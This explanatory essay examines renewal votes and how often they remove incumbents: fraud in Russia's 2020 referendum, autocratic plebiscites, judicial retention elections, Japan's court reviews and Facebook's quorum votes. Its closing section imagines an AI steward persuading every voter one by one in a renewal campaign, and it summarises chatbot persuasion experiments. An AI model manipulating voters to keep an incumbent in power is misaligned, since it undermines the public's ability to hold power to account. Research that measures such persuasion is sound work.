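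The researchers counted a percentage as whole if it was within 0.05 points of an integer. By chance, about one station in ten should have a whole percentage for turnout and about one in ten for the leader's share, so about 19% of stations should have at least one. Small stations can raise that figure, since at a station with 100 voters every turnout is a whole percentage. The researchers therefore simulated each election 10,000 times, starting from each station's real size and result, and compared the number of whole percentages in the simulations with the actual number.

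Russia's elections of 2000 and 2003 fell within the range expected from chance, but every federal election studied from 2004 to 2012 was far outside it. Tired officials rounding their counts can't explain the pattern, because there was no similar excess at half percentages such as 85.5%, and removing polling stations with round numbers of ballots made little difference.

In 2020 the excess reached 3,670 stations, a record for federal votes under Putin. In the town of Klintsy, nearly every odd-numbered station reported 90.0% turnout and nearly every even-numbered one reported 91.0%, a pattern that differences between villages and cities would not explain.

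The round percentages are stronger evidence of fraud than Shpilkin's estimate, but they are less useful for measuring its size. The test detects fraud only where officials aimed at a whole number, so it would miss an official who chose 85.3%. The 3,670 stations are under 4% of the total, and the test does not show how many false votes each reported. However, the excess of whole percentages appeared only in the high-turnout cluster, which gives Shpilkin's estimate some support by making it more reasonable to treat the other cluster as mostly honest.

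### Would an honest count have changed the outcome?

By Shpilkin's estimate, Yes won about 65% of the real votes, so the fraud did not turn a No into a Yes. As in the French vote of 1800, its largest effect was on turnout. The 65% doesn't measure support among all Russians, because many opponents boycotted the vote and some supporters probably saw no reason to turn out for a result that looked certain.

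Independent polling gives mixed evidence about what Russians wanted. Chaisty and Whitefield report that polls since the end of the Soviet Union had consistently found strong support for presidential term limits, and that trust in Putin fell by 10 percentage points between January and May 2020. They also describe a scholarly consensus that Putin was broadly popular. These findings are compatible, because voters can approve of a president and still want him to leave on time, though the ballot gave them no way to express both views.

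Even if most real voters did say Yes, the vote was probably a rubber stamp. Suppose 47 million people voted and officials added 26 million Yes votes, which are roughly the estimates in the Kennan Institute blog post. Yes would then have won the official count with more than about 22% of the real votes. This assumes that officials could have added as many votes if the public had been hostile as they did when it was fairly friendly. More observers and angrier opponents might have made that harder, but officials who expected to lose would also have had more reason to cheat. In the earlier test's terms, *b*, the chance of a Yes when most people privately want a No, was very high.

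Putin would also have kept his office after a No, since his term still had almost four years to run. He could have tried again or looked for another successor like Medvedev. After the Yes, he used the new rules to run in March 2024 and won. According to Re: Russia, Shpilkin also applied his method to that election and found at least 22 million added votes and an adjusted turnout of about 55%, compared with the official 77%.

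Chaisty and Whitefield argue that a narrow victory would not have been enough for the Kremlin, which wanted a strong popular mandate. This could explain why so many votes were added to a side that was already winning. Shpilkin estimates that only about 29% of the electorate genuinely voted Yes, compared with 53% in the official count. In the city of Kazan, polling stations formed an unusually tight cluster at about 65% turnout and 77% Yes. Multiplied together, these figures put the Yes vote at just over half of all registered voters. Some observers suspected that the Kremlin had wanted this result for the whole country.

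## What near-unanimous votes do for rulers

Other governments besides the Kremlin have worked hard on votes they could hardly lose. In October 2002 Iraq held a renewal vote on giving Saddam Hussein another seven years as president. Officials announced that all 11,445,638 eligible voters had turned out and voted Yes. The vote had no bearing on whether Saddam would stay, and few people can have believed the figure. Yet rulers have been producing results like this for two centuries, so they presumably benefit from them.

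### Where officials report 99%

Qvortrup, O'Leary and Wintrobe (*Explaining the Paradox of Plebiscites*, 2018) examined 162 referendums that autocratic and unfree states held between 1800 and 2012. Yes votes of 99% tended to come from autocracies with high ethnic fractionalization, meaning a high chance that two randomly chosen residents belong to different ethnic groups. That chance is 18% in a country split 90 to 10 between two groups, and 50% in one split evenly. To some extent, these votes also came from "sultanistic" regimes, where the ruler treats the state as his personal property. Communist states generally did not report yes votes that high.

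The proposed explanation is that some regimes need such a vote more than others. A communist party already has members in most workplaces who can make people display their loyalty, so a referendum adds little. A personal ruler without such a party can use a vote to make the whole population acknowledge him at once, which is more useful if the country is divided. Officials who invent a result could as easily announce 80%, but in a divided country people would then ask which group the other 20% belonged to. Saddam's Iraq fits this pattern fairly well, although he had a large party.

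Penadés and Velasco asked which dictatorships hold plebiscites at all. More than 41% of the authoritarian regimes in their data held at least one. Military rulers, such as Guinea's, and rulers who tolerated some political competition were more likely to call them. Most plebiscites came early in a regime's life, which counts against the idea that they are a step towards liberalisation. Average turnout was very high and the margins were huge.

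They also found that plebiscites are more common in ethnically homogeneous societies. This is compatible with the first study, because one finding is about how often plebiscites are held and the other is about the size of the reported majority. Homogeneous dictatorships could hold more plebiscites and win them with 85% or 90%, while divided ones hold fewer and report 99%.

### What a ruler gains from a certain Yes

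A dictator can lose power to people inside his regime or to people outside it, and Penadés and Velasco think a plebiscite protects him against both.

An implausibly large victory helps a ruler inside the regime partly because it shows that officials obey him. Thousands of them must do as they are told to report 99% from every province, and a general considering a coup will notice that they did. The ruler can also choose a question that divides his rivals. In the 1940s Franco asked Spaniards to approve making the state a monarchy, with a king to succeed him eventually, which royalist officers probably found easier to accept than an open-ended dictatorship. A plebiscite can also override a parliament or a court, as when Iran's government held one in 1953 to dissolve parliament. The protection is far from complete, since a coup with American backing overthrew that government soon afterwards.

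The main difficulty for opponents outside the regime is coordination. Millions of people may want a ruler gone without knowing how many others agree. They could find out from an honest vote, but a dishonest one hides the number and also shows them that almost anyone they meet may be willing to pass for a supporter.

### Ten people who all want the ruler gone

Preference falsification is central to the economist Timur Kuran's explanation of why unpopular regimes last and then collapse suddenly.

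Suppose ten people all want the ruler gone, but each will speak out only after a certain number of others have. The first will speak alone, the second needs one other person to speak first, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Once the first person speaks, the second does too, then the third, and so on until all ten have spoken.

If the second person needs two others to speak first instead of one, the first person speaks and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two. Visible opposition falls from ten people to one, even though private opinion has not changed and nine of the ten are as brave as before.

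A near-unanimous vote can raise these thresholds even if nobody believes the result. Someone who sees his neighbours go to vote Yes may decide that complaining to them is riskier than he thought. Some of them may even report him in order to look sincere.

The same example shows why such a regime can be fragile. If the second person's threshold drops back to one, all ten speak again. In 1986 Romania's ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, held a referendum on cutting the army, and officials reported a 100% Yes vote. Romania was communist, so it is an exception to the pattern in the first study. Three years later, part of a crowd in Bucharest jeered during one of his speeches, and he fled the city the next day.

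Nobody can measure thresholds in advance, and people may not know their own. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why a sudden collapse surprised everyone than for predicting the next one.

### What a secret ballot can't protect

If the ballot is truly secret, nobody has to wait for anyone else before voting No, so all ten people in the example would vote No, whatever their thresholds. If officials then count honestly and publish the result, each of the ten also learns that the other nine agree, which they could not safely have found out by asking.

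But people who campaign for a No have to do it in public. They have to print leaflets, hire a hall, sign a petition and sit at the polling table as named observers. In the second version of the example, ten people would vote No but only one would campaign. That may not matter if the ten have already decided, but it matters a great deal if thousands of undecided voters hear only from the government, or if nobody is willing to watch the count.

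A secret ballot makes a false count harder to expose. Someone who votes No can't prove it or see how others voted, so opponents need witnesses at the polling tables, as Chile's opposition had in 1988.

Turning up to vote can also reveal a voter's position. Some votes have a turnout quorum, a minimum share of eligible voters who must take part for the result to bind. Opponents then have a reason to stay at home, so anyone who goes to the polls looks like a supporter.

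Mexico's recall vote of April 2022 shows how a democracy can produce a lopsided result when opponents ignore the vote. Before taking office, President Andrés Manuel López Obrador had promised a vote halfway through his term as a check on presidential power, according to *Populist and authoritarian referendums* (Collin, 2019). About 92% of those who took part wanted him to stay, but turnout was only about 18%, far below the 40% quorum, because most of his opponents didn't vote. He was popular, but his support among the whole public was far below 92%, and the result didn't depend on intimidation or ballot stuffing.

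### Germany and Turkey, three votes each

| Vote | Question | Turnout | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1933 | Leave the League of Nations | 96% | 95% |
| Germany, 1934 | Combine the offices of president and chancellor in Hitler | 96% | 90% |
| Germany, 1938 | Approve the union with Austria | over 99% | 99% |
| Turkey, 2007 | Elect the president by popular vote | 67.5% | 69.0% |
| Turkey, 2010 | Amend the constitution, including the judiciary | 73.7% | 57.9% |
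| Turkey, 2017 | Create a stronger presidency | 85.4% | 51.4% |

Of the three German votes, the one in 1934 came closest to a renewal vote, since it was about Hitler's own position. President Hindenburg had died on 2 August and Hitler had already taken over his powers, so a No result on 19 August would have changed nothing. Even so, more than four million people voted No, seven weeks after Hitler had dozens of his rivals murdered. He never again held a plebiscite on his office alone. In 1938, voters gave a single answer on both the union with Austria, which was popular well beyond his party, and his list of candidates for parliament. The ballot paper had a large circle for Yes and a small one for No.

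Hitler had probably become more popular, but the rise from 90% to 99% does not measure how much, because the question and the risk of voting No had also changed. In 1933 the official returns had credited the regime with about 96% of the votes cast by prisoners in the Dachau concentration camp.

In Turkey, by contrast, approval fell with each referendum under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan while turnout rose. Collin points out that if repeated referendums deepened a ruler's legitimacy, approval should have risen or stayed high. Ignoring spoiled ballots, Yes voters made up 47% of the electorate in 2007, 43% in 2010 and 44% in 2017, while No voters went from 21% to 31% and then 41%. Erdoğan's support therefore held fairly steady, while the share of the electorate that turned out against him roughly doubled.

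The questions also differed, and many liberals voted Yes in 2010 because they thought the amendments would bring Turkey closer to European norms. Collin suggests that a system with falling approval may become brittle. Turks could see from the falling Yes share that the opposition was growing, but Erdoğan still won all three votes, the last amid complaints about irregularities, and then won the presidential elections of 2018 and 2023.

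### Do plebiscites keep dictators in power?

Penadés and Velasco compared 268 authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2008 to see whether plebiscites help rulers survive. Among regimes that had lasted to a given year, those that held at least one plebiscite had about a 27% lower risk of collapsing that year. In a second statistical model, which estimates lifespan directly, regimes with plebiscites lasted about 46% longer.

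The second model is better because the first assumes that the proportional difference in risk stays the same throughout a regime's life, which did not fit the data well. Neither estimate is precise. The published standard errors imply 95% ranges of roughly 6% to 45% for the reduction in hazard and 22% to 79% for the increase in regime life.

These are correlations, and the way the study codes plebiscites could produce some of the gap by itself. The study counts a regime as having held a plebiscite if it held one at any time, so regimes that last longer have more chances to qualify. If half of all dictatorships lasted 5 years and half lasted 20, whatever they did, and each had a 5% chance of holding a plebiscite in any year, the short-lived ones would have a 23% chance of ever holding one and the long-lived ones a 64% chance. The regimes with a plebiscite would then last about 16 years on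 average and the rest just under 10, a gap of 65% even though the plebiscites had no effect.

The real distortion is probably smaller, because most plebiscites came early in a regime. If they all took place in the first month, there would be almost no distortion.

Rulers also choose whether to hold a plebiscite, so the regimes that hold them may differ in other ways. A government that can get nearly everyone to a polling station has officials in every village, and those officials would help it survive even without a vote. The models control for income, natural resources, the type of regime and the number of other elections, but not for this kind of reach. But Penadés and Velasco suspect that insecure rulers are the ones who call plebiscites, which would bias a simple comparison toward understating the benefit.

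The first problem affects their year-by-year analysis less because it accounts for a regime's age. The risk of a coup fell in the first few years after a plebiscite, stayed low for about ten years, and then returned to normal. Protests followed a similar but weaker pattern, which was clear only in the version with the most controls, and that version used fewer than half of the observations.

One would expect a temporary effect if plebiscites silence opponents without changing their minds. But rulers often arrest people around the time of a vote, as Louis-Napoléon did in 1851, and those arrests could also explain a few quiet years. The evidence that plebiscites help dictators is stronger than the evidence for the 46% figure.

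### The rare defeats

Besides Chile's plebiscite of 1988, three of the clearest defeats for autocrats are these:

| Vote | Proposal | Result | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay, 1980 | A constitution that gave the armed forces a lasting role in government | 57% No | Civilians returned to power in 1985 |
| Poland, 1987 | Painful economic reforms and limited political ones, as two questions | 66% and 69% Yes, short of the required majority of all registered voters | The communists lost partly free elections in 1989 |
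| Zimbabwe, 2000 | A constitution with a strong presidency that ignored Robert Mugabe's past terms and allowed land seizures | 55% No | Mugabe stayed until 2017 |

In all three countries the opposition had organisations it could campaign through. Uruguay's two old parties had kept their networks through seven years of military rule, and shortly before the vote two opponents of the constitution argued against it in a televised debate. Zimbabwe had trade unions, a coalition of civic groups, a new opposition party and an independent daily newspaper. In Poland the banned union Solidarity called for a boycott. The boycott worked because the rules required a majority of all registered voters, so staying at home had the same effect as voting No.

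The governments also seem to have expected to win, and they published results that embarrassed them. They risked relatively little by doing so, because none of these votes would have removed anyone from office. The generals continued to rule Uruguay under the old arrangements. Mugabe accepted his defeat on television, but within weeks his supporters were occupying white-owned farms, and in April parliament passed the land clause that voters had just rejected.

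Chile's vote was different because a No there ended the ruler's presidency, though only after another year. The other three defeats are weaker evidence about renewal votes than they seem, because they show only that an autocrat may let an honest count stand when he keeps his office either way.

### The referendum as a shield

Matt Qvortrup, who co-wrote the study of 99% results, takes a much more favourable view of referendums in democracies. In *The Rise of Referendums*, Qvortrup (2017) argued that populist leaders generally lost the referendums they pushed for. He called the referendum a "people's shield", even when governments try to use it as a sword.

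Rulers can fail to get the result they want from a referendum, as Hugo Chávez did in 2007 and Viktor Orbán did in Hungary in October 2016. Orbán, the prime minister, asked Hungarians to reject the European Union's plan to resettle migrants, and about 98% of the valid votes went his way. But his opponents did not take part, and turnout fell short of the 50% quorum, so the result had no legal force.

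Collin reaches a similar conclusion about Europe. Apart from Brexit, populist referendums there mostly failed because voters said No, too few people turned out, or governments did not carry out non-binding results. In Africa, by contrast, votes since 2010 to extend presidents' powers or terms had passed with high approval. Like Versteeg and colleagues, she found that protests worked better than referendums. This suggests that the protection a referendum offers depends on who controls the vote.

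In *Government by Referendum* (2018), Qvortrup argues that referendums usually serve as a constitutional safeguard, but that Britain had no written constitution to stop David Cameron from using one for party purposes. Cameron lost the Brexit vote and resigned. By 2025 Qvortrup was more pessimistic. *A Rashomon-Like Reference on Referendums*, democracy.community's review of his latest book, quotes him as writing that referendums often give the appearance of popular power while strengthening an elite. He still thought they had a better record of restraining charismatic leaders.

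It is unclear how far this applies to renewal votes. Most of the referendums that leaders lost were about a policy or a constitutional change, so voters could rebuke a leader without removing him from office. De Gaulle and Cameron chose to resign after losing theirs.

A leader who loses a vote may also hold it again, in democracies as well as in Venezuela. In *The Rise of Referendums*, a companion to Qvortrup's article of the same main title, Topaloff (2017) accuses European governments of repeating referendums until they got their way. Denmark rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992 and accepted it in 1993. Ireland rejected European treaties in 2001 and 2008 and accepted each a year later. After French and Dutch voters rejected a European constitution in 2005, governments revived it as the Lisbon Treaty, which most ratified without a referendum.

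Governments that repeat a vote do not always get the result they want, however. In 1959 Ireland's governing party asked voters to replace proportional representation with a British-style system that would probably have helped it win more seats. About 52% voted No. The party tried again in 1968, and the No vote rose to 61%. Ireland still uses proportional representation.

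## Free votes that rarely refuse: judges and Facebook users

Voters can keep an incumbent almost every time even when nobody fears voting No, officials count the votes honestly, and an incumbent who loses leaves office. Most of the evidence comes from retention elections, which are regular yes-or-no votes on whether to keep a judge. Twenty American states hold them for their supreme courts, and many states hold them for lower courts too.

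Reformers proposed these votes in the early twentieth century, when party machines controlled many local courts. They wanted to weaken the parties' influence while keeping judges somewhat accountable to the public, according to *Alaska's Judicial Retention Elections*. California held the first ones in 1936. The best-known version is the Missouri Plan, which Missouri's voters adopted in 1940 and other states copied with variations:

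1. When a seat falls vacant, a commission of lawyers and lay members interviews applicants and sends the governor a short list.
2. The governor appoints somebody from the list.
3. After a year or more on the bench, the judge appears alone on the ballot at a general election, and voters say whether the judge should stay.
4. A Yes gives the judge a full term, with another vote at the end of it. A No creates a vacancy, and the commission draws up a new list.

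The fallback after removing a judge is mild, so voters don't have to keep a bad one for fear of what would follow. When Alaskans apparently voted out two judges in November 2026, the courts planned to use retired judges until the governor could appoint replacements, according to KYUK's *Alaska voters fire two Kenai judges, following judicial council’s recommendation* (2026).

### One defeat in a hundred

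The political scientists Larry Aspin and William Hall counted 50 defeats in 3,912 judicial retention votes held in ten states from 1964 to 1994, or about 1.3% (cited in Dann and Hansen, *Judicial Retention Elections*, 2001). That rate overstates how often a majority voted against a judge, because Illinois requires a 60% Yes vote. Illinois accounted for 28 of the 50 defeats, and only one of those 28 judges got less than half the vote. With a 50% threshold everywhere, 23 judges would have lost, or about one in 170.

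Later figures are similar. In November 2016, 99.7% of the local judges who faced retention votes kept their seats, according to Ballotpedia's *2016 local judicial election review*. State supreme court justices, who get more attention, have won 98% of their retention votes since 1990.

If the removal rate is 1%, it takes 100 votes on average to get a removal, and there is a 37% chance of none in 100 votes. For an office with one holder and a vote every four years, the average wait would be 400 years. These figures hold only if every vote carries the same risk, but the real risk is very uneven. According to LSE's *In many states simple elections to keep or fire judges* (2019), Aspin counted ten defeats of supreme court justices between 1964 and 2014, six of them on just two days, in California in 1986 and Iowa in 2010.

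Much of the judges' safety seems to come from not having an opponent. Between 1980 and 1995, state supreme court incumbents lost 19% of the time in partisan elections, 8.6% in nonpartisan ones and 1.7% in retention elections, according to ABA Journal's *Judging the Judges*. The states differ in other ways, so the gap isn't all due to the ballot. Still, Paul Wilson of Missouri has faced both partisan and retention elections. A governor appointed him to a county court in January 2010, and he lost a partisan election for that seat in November. The same governor appointed him to the state's Supreme Court two years later. He has since won two retention votes, each with about 63%, and KBIA's *Mid-Missouri voters retain Supreme Court justice, appellate judges* (2026) reports the latest.

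### Voters who skip the question

Between 1964 and 1994, more than a third of voters left the retention questions blank. Skipping was more common in populous districts, where ballots tend to be longer. In November 2026, the ballot in Arizona's Maricopa County listed 57 judges, and about a third of those who voted for governor did not vote on them, according to *Arizona should get rid of judicial retention elections*, an opinion piece by a former county recorder.

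Those who do answer usually know little about the judges. Dann and Hansen cite surveys in which most voters had trouble recalling the names of judicial candidates. When a judge has no opponent, there is usually no campaign either, so voters have little to remember. *Arizona Judicial Retention* (Arizona Attorney, 2008) found that judges on the same ballot receive very similar approval rates. This suggests that many people are expressing a general attitude to the courts or voting Yes out of habit.

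The working test for a rubber stamp is how often Yes wins when most people privately want a No. That test is hard to apply here because most people have no particular preference about most judges. A better question for these votes is whether a judge would lose if voters knew what the people in the courtroom know.

### What it took to lose

| Vote | Result | What opponents had |
|---|---|---|
| California, 1986 | Chief Justice Rose Bird lost with 34% Yes, and two colleagues with 40% and 43% | Death-penalty rulings, and a campaign led by the governor and district attorneys |
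| Nebraska, 1996 | David Lanphier lost by nearly two to one | Rulings on murder and term limits, and about $200,000 |
| Tennessee, 1996 | Penny White lost with 45% Yes | A ruling against one death sentence, and mass mailings |
| Iowa, 2010 | Three justices lost with 45–46% Yes | A 2009 ruling allowing same-sex marriage, and television advertising |
| Oklahoma, 2024 | Yvonne Kauger lost with just under 50% Yes | Conservative groups that also opposed two of her colleagues |
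| Pennsylvania, 2025 | Three justices won with 64–66% Yes | Control of the court at stake, but campaigns on both sides |

Bird had voted to overturn all 61 death sentences that came before her, which made the case against her easy to explain in an advertisement. Supporters and opponents spent more than $11 million on that campaign.

The Tennessee figures show how such a campaign works. Three appeals judges on the same ballot each received between 430,000 and 442,000 votes and won with 65% or 66%. White received about 238,000 Yes votes, 45% of her total, which implies that about 530,000 people voted on her. Compared with the other judges, she had roughly 45,000 fewer Yes votes and 140,000 more No votes. Most of the extra No votes probably came from people who skipped the other judges.

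Iowa shows the same pattern for one judge over time. In 2002 Chief Justice Marsha Ternus won with 482,748 Yes votes out of 636,351, according to Ballotpedia's *State supreme court retention election results, 1990-present*. In 2010 her Yes vote was only 8% lower, but the No vote rose from about 154,000 to 542,000. Her opponents mainly got people to answer a question they had previously ignored.

Anger over a ruling also fades. All seven Iowa justices had joined the marriage decision, but only three faced voters in 2010. A fourth won narrowly in 2012, and the last three won comfortably in 2016, including Mark Cady, who wrote the opinion. In California, the five justices on the ballot in 1990 had no organised opposition, and none of them had to spend much beyond the $2,300 filing fee.

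Pennsylvania's vote suggests that high stakes alone don't make a retention election hard to win. The three Democratic justices did only slightly worse than the state's average of nearly 68%, according to Ballotpedia (2025). Both parties were involved, so opponents weren't the only ones getting people to vote who would otherwise skip the question. Opponents also had no single ruling to campaign against, as those in California had with the death penalty.

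In California, the governor who helped lead the No campaign would name the replacements for any judges who lost. Iowa's campaigners had less to gain, since a commission would choose the short list of replacements and the marriage ruling would stand regardless. They may have mainly wanted to warn other judges.

### The results of November 2026

Arizona's voters removed three judges in 2026, all by narrow margins. Anni Hill Foster of the Court of Appeals lost by 4,222 votes out of more than a million. The Yes vote for Julie Mata, a trial judge, fell from 75.8% in 2022 to 48.7%, according to *Arizona judge ousters spur push for judicial election reform*.

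None of the three had issued a ruling as notorious as those in California or Iowa, but they had opponents in both parties, who circulated lists of judges to reject. Some Republicans objected to Foster's rulings on election procedures, while progressive groups objected to her earlier work for a Republican governor. Opposition from one side was usually not enough, since the county's Republican committee opposed 24 judges, including these three, and the other 21 kept their seats.

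The Republicans also seem to have ignored who would choose the judges' replacements. A Republican governor had appointed all three judges, and a Democratic governor, whom polls had shown well ahead in her own race, would now appoint their successors. If party organisations can overlook this, ordinary voters with 57 names in front of them probably will too.

*Three Arizona judges poised for rare losses in retention elections* (Ohm, 2026) reports that all three had favourable official evaluations. In Alaska, by contrast, voters followed the official advice. The state's judicial council recommended removing two judges, its first such advice since 2014. It found one discourteous to court staff and reported that the other had signed false statements about overdue cases to get paid. Both were losing in the early count, by 16 and 18 points.

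Utah's early returns looked similar. Republicans had campaigned against Justice Jill Pohlman over rulings on gerrymandering and abortion, but close to 80% of voters had voted to keep her. Only one of the 57 judges was trailing, and that was the only one the state's evaluators had not recommended (Gehrke, 2026, *Despite being targeted by conservatives, voters keep Utah Justice Jill Pohlman*).

Unfavourable evaluations don't always reach voters, though. In a Nebraska bar association poll, only 38.5% of lawyers recommended keeping Judge Cindy Volkmer, yet she was winning 75% of the vote (Wendling, *48 Nebraska judges all leading up-or-down votes to stay in office*). In Cook County, Illinois, all 61 judges won, but a record 19 got less than 70%, which put them within 10 points of the 60% they needed (Herzog, 2026, *Every Cook County circuit judge wins retention, but voter scrutiny is growing*).

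### Competence or capture?

A 99% success rate could mean that nearly all the judges deserve to stay. Commissions screen them before appointment, and some weak judges presumably retire before they can lose. Utah's evaluators objected to one judge in 57, or 1.8%. If they are right, voters who remove 1% or 2% of judges are removing about the right number. Reformers also never meant voters to remove judges for unpopular but legally sound rulings. Joseph Grodin, who lost his seat alongside Bird, later argued that voters should not judge a justice by the results of particular cases.

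The opposite explanation is capture, in which incumbents and their allies control the process that is supposed to judge them. *Constitutionally speaking, does retention matter?* says retention elections are close to a lighter form of life tenure and argues that they mostly protect incumbents. The legal profession supplies the judges, many of the people who screen them and much of the information about their work, so voters are unlikely to find out if its standards are too low.

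Alaska and Utah somewhat support the favourable view, because voters there seem to have told a warning from routine approval. Nebraska counts against it. But the evidence covers only four judges, and the lawyers who answered the Nebraska poll may have had grievances.

Arizona's chief justice, Ann Scott Timmer, called the 2026 defeats devastating and compared them to "shooting fish in a barrel", because some judges hadn't known about the campaigns against them. Early ideas for reform include longer terms and requiring a larger No vote to remove a judge. Her complaint about the campaigns is fair, but both changes would protect incumbents, and she faces voters herself in 2028. The changes would need the legislature's approval and a referendum. In 2024, 77.7% of Arizona's voters rejected a plan that would have spared judges with good evaluations from further retention votes. Voters evidently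 value the power to remove judges even though they rarely use it.

### The effect of a threat that is rarely carried out

A vote can influence an incumbent without removing anybody. A judge cares how much a particular decision would raise the risk of losing. Suppose an ordinary judge has a 0.3% chance of losing and a judge targeted by a campaign has a 30% chance. If one judge in 100 is targeted, the overall removal rate is only about 0.6%, but a judge considering an unpopular ruling may face a hundredfold increase in risk.

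Evidence from Pennsylvania, where trial judges keep their seats through retention votes, suggests that judges respond to these votes. In 2004 the political scientists Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon reported on more than 22,000 criminal cases there and found that sentences grew harsher as a judge's next vote approached. They attributed at least 1,800 years of imprisonment to this effect. They reasoned that voters know little about sentencing but will hear about a criminal who got off lightly and then reoffended, and are much less likely to hear about one who spent too long in prison.

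The same researchers later studied Kansas, where some districts choose judges in partisan elections and others use retention votes. They found harsher sentences in the partisan districts, which suggests that a possible rival adds pressure that a retention vote lacks.

The power to remove incumbents can discipline them even if it is rarely used, but it won't necessarily improve their work, because it encourages whatever is easiest to defend against attack advertisements. The pressure may also be growing, since average spending per seat in supreme court retention elections rose from $17,000 in 2001–08 to $178,000 in 2009–14, according to the American Bar Association's *Rethinking Judicial Selection*.

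### Japan's crosses

Japan's voters review each Supreme Court justice at the first general election after the justice's appointment, and again at the first general election held ten or more years later. Most justices join the court in their sixties, and all must retire at 70, so they rarely face a second review. The reviews began in 1949, and no justice has lost one.

Voters put a cross by the name of any justice they want to dismiss. A blank counts as a vote against dismissal, and voters have no way to record approval. They can refuse the whole ballot paper, but they can't abstain on one justice while judging another. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1952, reasoning that the review is essentially a recall, so only people who actively want a dismissal should count towards one. The argument is coherent, but the court was ruling on a system that protects its own members.

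Suppose 30% of voters want a justice out, 20% want the justice to stay and 50% have no opinion. If those with no opinion skip the question, as many Americans do, the justice loses by 60% to 40%. In Japan, where a blank counts as a vote to keep the justice, the justice survives by 70% to 30%.

Two justices faced review on 8 February 2026. In Tokyo, 17.4% of voters put a cross by the first name and 17.3% by the second, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Election Administration Commission (2026). The near-identical figures suggest that most of these voters were objecting to the court or the government in general. In the cities of Okinawa Prefecture, the shares were higher, at 23% and 21%. A blank could mean approval, ignorance or indifference, so the number of blanks is a poor measure of support for either justice.

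### Facebook's 30 per cent rule

In 2009 Facebook promised its users a vote on changes to its terms. The result would bind the company if more than 30% of active users took part, and would otherwise be advisory.

| Vote | People who voted | Needed to bind | Share for the company's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | about 665,000 | 60 million | about 74% |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | about 270 million | 13% |
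| December 2012 | 668,872 | about 300 million | 12% |

Facebook adopted its own proposal all three times. In 2009 the voters had agreed with it, so the lack of a quorum made no difference. In both 2012 votes, the lack of a quorum allowed the company to overrule nearly nine in ten voters.

Facebook's December proposal included abolishing user votes. More than 20,000 comments on the plan triggered a last ballot under the old rules, according to The Daily Dot. In that ballot, 589,141 people voted to keep those rules. Turnout was under 0.07%, and about 450 times as many people would have had to vote within a week to make the result binding. Elliot Schrage, a Facebook vice president, announced in *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) that the company would adopt the changes.

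There is little sign of fraud or intimidation. An outside auditor checked the count, and Facebook published a result that embarrassed the company. Facebook also emailed more than a billion users about the vote (Talking Points Memo, *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*). Most of them probably didn't care enough about a long legal document to vote on it. Those who did care had seen in June that an 87% vote against the company changed nothing, so not voting was reasonable for them too.

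When the June vote opened, Schrage wrote in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* that the company would review the voting process, because Facebook had grown from 200 million to more than 900 million users and now answered to regulators in America and Ireland. The growth had made the quorum hopeless. Facebook ended the votes later that year, but it could have lowered the quorum instead. Its lawyer had said in 2009 that it would, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*. Critics had already called the scheme "democracy theatre" that year.

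### How a quorum turns silence into consent

A turnout quorum favours whichever side wins if too few people vote. Orbán's proposal failed when Hungary's 2016 referendum missed its quorum, whereas Facebook's proposal went through when too few of its users voted. The rules for a renewal vote could either keep the incumbent after a low turnout or let its mandate lapse.

Suppose removal requires a No majority and a turnout of at least 300 out of 1,000 eligible voters. Opponents can bring out 280 people, and supporters can bring out 100. If both groups vote, turnout is 380 and the incumbent loses by 280 to 100. If the supporters stay at home, turnout is 280 and the incumbent stays, even though every vote was a No. The incumbent therefore does best by not campaigning. If the mandate lapsed after a low turnout instead, opponents would have the same reason to boycott.

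One remedy is to drop the quorum. Another is to require a minimum number of No votes, say 200 in this example, as well as a majority. The 280 opponents would then win whether or not the supporters turned out, so nobody would gain by not voting. Unlike Facebook's quorum, the minimum would have to be realistic.

An incumbent that controls the voter roll can make a quorum harder to reach. DW's *Facebook in the firing line* reports critics' objection that somebody could count as an "active" Facebook user without visiting the site. If a roll lists a billion accounts but only 600 million of their owners are likely to see a notice of the vote, a 30% quorum requires half of those owners to vote. The incumbent could raise that share by adding dormant accounts or putting the notice where fewer people look.

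Facebook kept the voter roll, wrote the proposals and ran the news feed through which many users would hear about them. The auditor could confirm how many people had voted, but not how many would have voted if someone else had told them about the vote.

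## What AI persuasion could do to a renewal campaign

Judges facing a retention vote rarely campaign, and Pinochet's side in 1988 had fifteen free minutes of television a night. An AI steward could hold a separate conversation with every voter willing to talk to it, respond to each one's complaints, and continue the next day. Nobody has tested this in a renewal vote. But in large experiments since 2024, researchers have found that talking with an AI system changes people's political views more than most campaign tools do, though much of the change wears off.

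### Chatbots before real elections

In these experiments, people typically rate a candidate or policy from 0 to 100, chat with an AI system instructed to win them over, and then rate the candidate or policy again. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 is still opposed, so a 10-point shift doesn't mean that 10% of people changed their vote.

Lin and colleagues ran experiments of this kind around real elections. More than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by around 2–3 points, and they put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point.

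People who initially opposed the candidate moved more. *Voters can be rapidly swayed by AI chatbots* (2025) reports that likely Trump voters shifted 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. David Rand, a senior author, said in The Straits Times' *AI chatbots can influence voters, studies show* that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched their voting intention, and one in 25 in the United States. About a third of the American effect remained after a month.

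The experiment closest to a renewal vote concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, a yes-or-no question with no candidates. The shift reached double digits. Most people had probably given the measure little thought, which would have made them easier to persuade. Voters who had lived under a steward for several years might have firmer views.

### Against debaters and canvassers

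In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In three of their four experiments, participants recruited online discussed one of ten British policies by text with either an AI or a person, without being told which. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

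| Who did the persuading | Average shift, compared with a non-political chat |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| The best of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
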